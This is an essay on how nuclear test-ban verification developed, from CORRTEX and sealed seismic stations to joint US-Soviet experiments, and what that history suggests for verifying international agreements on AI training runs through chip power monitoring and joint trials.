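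Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the end nearest the bomb, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration predicted accuracy within a factor of 1.3, based on four trials in Nevada.

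That was better than a factor of two, but seismologists could also improve their estimates. If several methods have independent random errors, combining them reduces the uncertainty. With *Z* methods that are each accurate within a factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining three methods, each with a factor-of-two uncertainty, therefore reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union, and a few Soviet explosions of known yield, would have improved accuracy further. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. With CORRTEX, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. In a joint experiment in 1988, it estimated the yield of an American test at slightly over the limit.

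The choice of method also affected which treaties could follow. CORRTEX works only if the host announces the explosion and lets engineers drill beside it, so it can't detect a secret test or help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official until 1987, wrote afterwards that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw these limitations as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* something similar.

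The administration also turned down a chance to get better evidence. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House refused, while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory.

Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that was suing for the release of Soviet test data, so neither was a neutral judge of seismology. But the officials' admissions strongly support their account. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. In the 14 years since the limit took effect, the United States had carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

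This kind of obstruction can be hard to tell from honest doubt, since both lead critics to ask for more evidence. A useful test is whether the critics will say in advance what result would satisfy them and then support the experiment. Before a trial of a power monitor on AI chips, for example, they could name an acceptable detection rate, an acceptable false-alarm rate and the opponent the monitor will be tested against.

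### The case for strict standards

Strict standards are not always a pretext, because governments do cheat, and a treaty that one side can secretly break is worse than no treaty for the side that keeps it. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, told the Senate that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard allows small violations to go undetected but requires large ones to be caught early.

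In 1963 the Joint Chiefs made a serious argument that the planned system might miss the tests from which weapons designers learned the most. They estimated that it could detect explosions down to magnitude 4, which corresponded to 1 kiloton in granite, 2 in Nevada's volcanic rock, 11 to 22 in loose sediment, and perhaps 50 to 100 in a large cavity. Defence officials had concluded that designers could study most of the important principles with tests below 3 kilotons. John McCone, the director of the CIA, feared that the treaty would stop American progress without reliably stopping Soviet progress.

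Later measurements weakened this case, because the network would have worked better than the Joint Chiefs expected and cavities were harder to use. But the Joint Chiefs could not have known that, and their remedy was not obviously obstructive. They wanted the treaty to permit tests too small to detect, so that neither side would have to trust the other not to conduct them. Weapons development would have continued as a result.

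Delay was less of a problem for a test ban than it would be for AI. Under the American proposal of February 1963, a government had up to 60 days to submit its data on a suspicious event, and the two sides then had 19 days to exchange information and arrange the visit. Inspectors had six weeks to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres and another 30 days to report. If every step took the full time allowed, the result would arrive about five months after the explosion, or 8 to 11 months after if the inspectors had to drill. This was tolerable because a country needs years to turn a test into deployed weapons.

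The training run in the earlier example finishes in 29 days, and its owner can then copy and use the model immediately. An accurate report four months later might still come too late to keep the owner from benefiting. So an AI agreement may need a stricter standard for speed than the test ban did, even if the parties accept a lower chance of catching minor violations.

### Access and secrets

A government can also have good reasons to refuse the access that another government wants. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. If a government needs at least ten inspections to feel safe and its rival thinks more than five would expose too much, no number will satisfy both,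 even if both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

The test-ban talks fit this account fairly well. Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. To limit the risk of spying, the Americans offered to use Soviet transport, admit one Soviet observer per inspector, and let the host exclude sensitive defence buildings. The last concession could have hidden a Soviet violation as well as Soviet secrets, and the Joint Chiefs objected that a large excluded area would amount to a veto on inspection.

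Governments can ease this trade-off in two ways. Better remote detection reduces the number of visits a government needs, as Vela's results did, and better rules for each visit reduce how much the visit reveals. By February 1963 the two sides had moved closer on both the number of visits and the rules, but not close enough to reach an agreement.

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare its large AI training runs in advance and let the other check its records of chip use. Daley claims that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. Better analysis of the records makes violations easier to find, but also lets inspectors infer more about secret work. If the countries respond by hiding more of their records, each becomes less certain that the other is complying, and opponents at home can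 use that uncertainty to demand more access.

Power monitoring could eventually reveal more than an operator agreed to disclose. An operator might let inspectors record the current its chips draw because today's classifiers mainly distinguish training from other work, but a later classifier might be able to estimate a model's size or design from the same recording. Inspectors could also apply the new classifier to old recordings, so deleting data promptly would help. A seismogram was unlikely to create a comparable problem because it contained little besides the movement of the ground.

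Daley's claim describes a risk, but some technical progress could reduce it. If the network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed worked, inspectors could learn more about compliance without learning more about the model, because they would receive only hashes. Researchers can help by measuring what a mechanism reveals as well as what it detects. The power-monitoring experiments of 2026 did not set out to measure both.

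### What the delay cost

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to the partial treaty. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales see no sign that the partial treaty restrained the superpowers' development of nuclear weapons, although it greatly reduced fallout. A comprehensive treaty was not ready for signature until 1996.

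The demand for better verification was only partly to blame for this. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban in 1963 even if the two sides had agreed on a quota. Monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s, and for most of the time after that the obstacle was that governments wanted to keep testing.

A ban in 1963 might also have prevented less than its supporters hoped. Governments would have kept the weapons they already had. France and China refused to sign even the partial treaty and would have continued testing, though they conducted fewer than 200 of the later underground tests. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, expected laboratories to keep making modest improvements without tests and thought secret tests below the detection threshold could achieve more.

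The treaty might not have lasted, either. The Joint Chiefs wanted a simple way to withdraw if a country outside the treaty carried out a nuclear test, and China did so in October 1964. By then Kennedy was dead, and Khrushchev had just lost power. So 1,500 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of tests the delay allowed. But as an illustration, even a one in five chance of a signed treaty that prevented half of those tests would have meant 150 fewer tests in expectation.

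The political opening was also much shorter than the time seismologists needed. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both ready to discuss numbers for only about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

### A numerical comparison

A simple calculation shows when it would be worth proposing a mechanism early. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the chance that a usable method exists when the political opening arrives is 0.2 if researchers wait until they have proved it, and 0.4 if they propose it early and so attract money and people. Early proposal also has a probability *d* of discrediting the method, which leaves only a quarter of its value. If a usable method with a good reputation is worth 1, early proposal is worth

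0.4 × [(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × 0.25] = 0.4(1 − 0.75*d*)

Waiting is worth 0.2, while proposing early is worth 0.31 if the risk of discredit, *d*, is 30%. The two are equal when 0.75*d* = 0.5, so proposing early is better until *d* reaches two thirds.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that proposing early doubles the chance of success. This is probably the weakest input, because the historical evidence that naming a goal brings money is mixed. If proposing early raised the chance only from 0.2 to 0.25, the break-even risk would fall to about 27%. If being discredited destroyed all of the method's value, the break-even risk in the original example would be 50%.

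The calculation also leaves out the risk of premature commitment. Suppose proposing a method early has a 10% chance of locking a bad design into a treaty, and that this would do as much harm as a good method would do good. That would subtract 0.1 from the expected value of proposing early, which would then be the better choice only if *d* were below one third.

Researchers could also announce only the goal. If that gave a 0.3 chance of a usable method and a 5% risk of discredit, it would be worth 0.29. A specific design with a 0.4 chance and a 40% risk would be worth almost the same, 0.28. Announcing only the goal is safer, but a specific design may get engineers started sooner.

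Short AI timelines change the inputs because they leave researchers less time before the opening. The next table varies only the two chances of success and still assumes that discredit leaves a quarter of the value.

| Time until the opening | Chance of a usable method after waiting | Chance after early proposal | Early proposal is better if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.02 | 0.03 | 44% |
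| Two years | 0.05 | 0.15 | 89% |
| Five years | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Fifteen years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22% |

If a verification method won't be needed for fifteen years, researchers can wait until it works before proposing it, because it will probably be ready anyway and proposing it early would needlessly risk discredit. If it will be needed in two years, almost any risk of discredit is worth taking, since waiting nearly guarantees that there will be nothing to use. If it will be needed in six months, the choice makes little difference, because neither course is likely to produce a new method in time.

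Rushing a design could also change the other inputs. Researchers would have less time to find its faults, which raises the risk of discredit, and less time to repair its reputation afterwards. If a discredited design had no value left in the two-year case, the break-even risk would fall from 89% to 67%.

A short timeline may also change whether governments want an agreement. Daley points out that advance warning is most useful when neither side expects a small lead to last. If the leading country believes its lead will soon become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring, however well the method works, and neither strategy has a chance to succeed. But if a chance for an agreement does come within months, perhaps after a serious accident, governments would have to rely on existing methods, mainly chip registries, inspectors' visits and interviews, and decide whether those are enough.

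## Proposing joint experiments instead of finished designs

Researchers can propose a goal without a finished design and invite scientists from the rival state to help test several ways of reaching it. Engineers then have something to build, and nobody has to defend a number that hasn't been measured. American and Soviet scientists tried versions of this from 1962 onwards, with very mixed results.

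### Sealed seismic stations

American and Soviet scientists suggested the "black boxes" at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, according to Freeman Dyson's *Pugwash 1962*. The idea offered a way around a dispute over who would staff monitoring stations. In 1958 Western experts had refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. As Richards and Zavales explain, someone could switch a few wires in most seismographs and make an explosion's first upward motion look like a downward one, which would suggest an earthquake. The Soviet government regarded foreign staff as possible spies.

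In early 1963, the Federation of American Scientists described a black box as an unmanned station in an earthquake zone, with sealed recording equipment controlled by an international body or the other side. The seal would make it harder for the host to alter the records.

Stations inside the Soviet Union would also be closer to any explosion there. Seismic waves are strong out to about 1,000 km, so a nearby station can record events too weak for distant stations to detect. But a circle with that radius covers 3.1 million square kilometres, so three stations could have covered at most 42% of the Soviet Union's roughly 22.4 million at close range. Seismologists also need records from several stations to locate an event. The three stations would have been more useful if the governments had put them all in the main earthquake zones.

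The idea reached the White House within weeks. The transcript *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records President Kennedy discussing a Soviet proposal with his advisers. Kennedy objects that it would mean three years of "unpoliced moratorium", and Llewellyn Thompson asks whether "those automatic stations" would make a difference.

In November the Soviet negotiators proposed the stations as a replacement for both internationally supervised posts and on-site inspections. The stations suited them because a sealed machine could not observe its surroundings. The Western governments wanted the stations in addition to inspections. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the idea worthy of "intensive development" but wrote that many more than two or three stations would be needed, and that their data would still leave the cause of some events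 in doubt. Joseph Godber, a British minister, gave Parliament the same answer on 19 December, according to Hansard (1962).

The two governments made some progress on the details. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations to suit the Americans, according to a note printed with Kennedy's letter of 28 December. But they never tested a station together. They could have installed one in each country for a year and counted how many events remained unidentified, which would have given them some basis to decide how many inspections a station could replace. Instead they bargained over the number of stations. In July 1963 the Americans brought a seismologist, Frank Press, to the final talks in Moscow and tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet colleagues. The Soviet side replied that those colleagues were all away or otherwise unavailable.

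### Twenty years of data-exchange trials

In 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, in which government seismologists from East, West and neutral countries worked out how to exchange data on earthquakes and explosions. Their instructions did not let them judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. That restriction may be why the group survived, since its members could measure the system's performance together while their governments disagreed about how good it had to be.

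The group ran three large trials.

| Trial | What the participating stations sent | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly summaries, such as arrival times and wave sizes, over the network that weather services use | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings | Four experimental data centres |
| From 1995 | Continuous recordings from the main stations, and other recordings on request | One prototype data centre near Washington |

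More than 30 countries took part in each trial. The seismologists could compare the system's findings with individual countries' records, and they changed the design between trials. After 1991 they replaced the four centres with one. For the third trial they planned a network of about 20 arrays and 30 single stations, which Richards and Zavales compare with the Geneva network of 1958.

The 1996 treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, 120 auxiliary ones and a single data centre, which is recognisably the system the group had been operating. The Geneva experts had specified a network in a report before anyone had run even a small version of it. The later group found its mistakes in trials, when correcting them required only its members' agreement.

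This approach was slow. The group met for 18 years before governments began negotiating the 1996 treaty, and during the first 14 of those years the superpowers carried out nearly 500 underground nuclear explosions. Politics also limited what the seismologists could try. The Soviet delegation did not support prompt exchange of full recordings until 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

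### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and it also doubted that anyone could verify such a moratorium. Private scientists decided to find out whether verification was possible. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is a first-hand account of what followed.

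In October 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposed a non-governmental laboratory for detecting nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, independently developed a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran suggested jointly operated stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov consulted colleagues, sought his government's approval over a weekend, and signed an agreement.

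The American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, one of them on a granite outcrop about 200 km away. They put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise, and chose instruments that could record faster vibrations than the ones normally used for earthquakes.

Two recordings that a Norwegian array made on 14 September 1979 show the advantage of faster vibrations. The signal from a distant earthquake dominates between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, but a sharp peak from an explosion of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan appears between 3.2 and 5.2. An explosion in a cavity or during an earthquake might therefore be easier to find than critics of a ban assumed, if the rock between it and the station transmits fast vibrations well.

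The team could not test this on Soviet nuclear explosions at first, because there were none until February 1987. Instead, they measured background noise and used nearby chemical explosions to learn how well the rock transmitted seismic waves. American seismologists had lacked this kind of measurement when they estimated Soviet yields from experience in Nevada. Soviet seismologists followed the team with work in Nevada two years later.

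The official response was uneven. The Soviet government had let Americans work near its test site with scientific instruments, though in 1963 it had refused to consider anything similar. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained. The measure didn't become law, and in 1987 the White House refused to let a government agency build a larger network. But in April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. Van der Vink and Paine report that the plans came to include about 20 stations on former Soviet territory, with a comparable number in the United States sending data in return.

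### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran a joint experiment to test ways of verifying the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, in particular CORRTEX, the American method that uses a cable in a hole beside the bomb. Each government set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September, while scientists from the other side measured the yield.

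In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan island, and seismologists who applied the Nevada formula to the signal estimated 300 kilotons. Such errors were a good reason to want explosions of known size. The 1974 treaty addressed them by requiring the parties to exchange data on past tests in each kind of rock. But the exchange depended on ratification, the United States had not ratified the treaty, and the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

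According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from distant stations. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' preferred method had shown an American "violation", while the method the Americans called unreliable had put the test within the limit.

The readings were less contradictory than they looked. If the true yield was 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was accurate within a factor of 1.3, as the administration had predicted, 95% of its readings would fall between 108 and 182. The result illustrated that any method will sometimes show a violation when an honest party tests close to the limit. It was useful mainly because both methods had measured the same explosion. With CORRTEX alone, the Soviet side would have had no second measurement to compare with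 the apparent violation.

Officials changed their position, though not entirely because of the experiment. The governments agreed on new verification rules that combined on-site measurement with seismic stations, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty. The American government also softened its accusations of "likely" Soviet violations. Its February 1990 report said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

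Independent scientists learned less from the experiment. The American government refused to release the data from the Soviet explosion, even though the Soviet side had apparently agreed, and a lawsuit to obtain the data failed. Outsiders learned more from a Soviet journal, which published the yields of many past explosions in 1989. Seismologists had Norwegian recordings of a wave that travels through the Earth's crust for four of these explosions, and all four fell within the factor of 1.3 that the administration had claimed for CORRTEX. Although the sample was small, anyone could check the data.

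### Experiments and politics

Gorbachev explains the progress towards a test ban in the late 1980s at least as well as the joint experiments that took place at the same time. Von Hippel (2013) writes that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust", which wanted to end the arms race, and that American scientists did not know this when they began working with him. Gorbachev had stopped testing 11 months before the seismometers reached Kazakhstan. So the stations seem to have helped the political change, but they were also partly a result of it.

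Governments have also stopped experiments for political reasons. In 1979 the American delegation to the test-ban talks proposed installing an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, without waiting for agreement on a larger network. The Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new controls on technology exports barred it from supplying the equipment.

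The successful demonstration did not settle the matter quickly either. The Senate took six years to agree to the testing moratorium that the House had backed in 1986. By the time President Bush signed it in October 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the new Kazakh authorities had closed the Semipalatinsk site after popular protests. The law did require the government to start negotiating a complete ban, but it is hard to say how much the three seismic stations contributed to that.

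Some verification methods have worked in tests but gone unused. Steve Fetter, an American physicist, showed in a joint study with Soviet scientists that inspectors could estimate how much plutonium a reactor had made from trace elements in its graphite. An American laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that governments have not yet included it in an agreement. They also describe a one-day experiment in July 1989 in which a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from nuclear warheads on the cruiser *Slava* from 70 metres away. American negotiators had said that only intrusive inspections could distinguish nuclear from conventional cruise missiles on ships. The experiment weakened that objection, although a navy trying to hide a warhead would presumably add shielding.

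These accounts come largely from participants. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran helped organise the projects they describe, and Paine worked on the 1986 House measure as a congressional aide. They would naturally remember the experiments as important. Their practical advice is still plausible. They found that demonstrations and visits drew much more attention from governments and the public than papers did.

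The experiments couldn't make a government want an agreement, but they probably removed a technical excuse for refusing one and shortened the work once governments wanted it. Formal negotiations on the 1996 treaty took less than three years, and the negotiators could adopt a monitoring system that was already running. They might have spent much of that time arguing about its design if seismologists had begun work on it only in 1994. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that some of the research on AI verification takes a long time however many people work on it, because its steps have to be done in order.

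### Joint research on AI verification

Several proposals for AI resemble the early stages of this work. Shih and colleagues, whose group includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss how the two countries could carry out "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. They also look at how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. A joint experiment needs such a claim because the two teams have to agree in advance on what counts as success. Panda and McKeon, who come from the nuclear field, propose an "expert verification exchange".

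Harack and colleagues describe a system the two sides could eventually build together, with simple monitoring hardware in each country's data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both, that can analyse the records without revealing secrets. They argue that research now would make later agreements easier by lowering the cost and easing security concerns. A small version, with a few racks of chips and a harmless model, would show whether engineers from both countries could agree that a computer was clean, which may be harder than the engineering.

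The official US-Chinese talks have so far had other priorities. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes one of them, a channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither that channel nor the talk of sharing test methods is a joint trial of a verification mechanism.

Even companies in the same country find joint testing difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. These tests would have examined how the models behave rather than detected hidden training runs, but they would have required much of the same trust.

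The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a less demanding approach called "AI safety in parallel". It considers binding, enforceable agreements probably impossible for now and suggests that each country advance its own technical work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the same framework and recommends that the countries exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods.

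Researchers could test verification methods this way too. A laboratory in each country could record the power use of its own chips while training the same public model, then exchange the recordings and see whether each side's classifier works on the other's data. The Group of Scientific Experts worked similarly, with each country running its own stations. The experiment would also avoid the problem that stopped the Obninsk station, because nobody would have to ship restricted chips to China. But each laboratory would have to trust the other's recordings, so a later trial would need visitors with their own instruments, as in Kazakhstan.

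Joint AI trials should also arouse less suspicion than seismic ones. A trial of a training detector needs only a small, harmless training run, whereas the most informative seismic experiment was a nuclear explosion, which the treaty would ban. In March 1961 the Americans even offered to seek a law letting Soviet scientists look inside the devices they used for seismic research, to show that they were not secretly developing weapons.

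Secrecy about evasion is a bigger problem. A joint trial should include determined attempts to cheat, but a government that knows a good way to defeat a monitor has a reason to save it for its own use or to keep it from others, as the American government did with decoupling. If nobody defeats the monitor, it may be sound, or a side that could defeat it may have chosen not to. Offering independent teams prizes for defeating the monitor would help, since they would gain nothing by staying quiet.

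Dong favours a joint scientific effort but warns that expecting verification to take politics completely out of technology would be naive. People still have to decide where to set the limits and which test data to trust.

### Wording that leaves room for correction

A proposal for joint experiments can still become a commitment if officials treat the first prototype as the agreed design. Cautious wording in the proposal offers some protection. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes what states "could eventually" verify, and warns that the methods need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

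Readers often skip honest caveats like these, as they apparently did with the "limitations" in the Geneva experts' communiqué. A number is harder to overlook, especially with its margin of error. It would help if everyone who cites Kimpson's result wrote "one false alarm in 8.8 hours, on one chip, with no attempt to evade" instead of "a promising detector".

The error rates a detector must meet also determine how long to test it. If it catches all 59 violations in a trial, its designers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations, since a worse detector would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). To show with the same confidence that it raises false alarms on less than 0.1% of honest jobs, they need to test about 3,000 honest jobs without a false alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that monitors 20,000 honest jobs a year could still raise about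 20 false alarms. A proposal can therefore state in advance how large a trial must be before anyone may call the method ready.

The calculation is valid only if the trial resembles what a cheater would do. Testing fifty-nine copies of one disguise shows that the detector works against that disguise, but a different one may still fool it, as happened to Gargiulo and Kulp. It would be better for the other side, or an independent team, to invent the violations and keep them secret until the test. The proposal should also include a commitment to publish failures.

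Detailed proposals carry risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that research on verification could guide evaders, and that others could misuse the mechanisms. But it also argues that detail makes discussions of an agreement more concrete. For most AI mechanisms, the benefit of detail probably outweighs the risks at this stage, because a weakness that researchers find before a treaty is much easier to fix. Once a system is in use, the parties may reasonably want to keep some details of any unfixed weakness private.

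Testing several methods side by side protects against commitment to any one of them. In Nevada, comparing CORRTEX with seismology kept a high reading from leading to an accusation. For AI, separate teams could check the same declared training run using a power monitor, a network tap and a partial re-run, with each team reporting its result before seeing the others'. The methods should fail for different reasons, because agreement between methods that share a weakness is poor evidence. A proposal that names only one method is easy for critics to attack, and it gives supporters a reason to defend that method even after the evidence has turned against it.

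A treaty can also allow for honest mistakes. The 150-kiloton treaty let each side exceed the limit slightly once or twice a year, because weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. An AI agreement might treat a small overrun in training computation the same way, with the other parties asking for an explanation instead of making an accusation. The parties would have to keep the allowance small, since a developer who can count on it will plan to use it.

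Review dates are the hardest safeguard to get right. A fixed expiry date lets either government end its commitment by refusing to renew. If the old rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, nobody has to revise anything, as with the European compute threshold. A compromise would keep the limit in force and let only the technical method expire. The agreement would name a fallback, such as more frequent inspections, that both sides would find less convenient than agreeing on a replacement.
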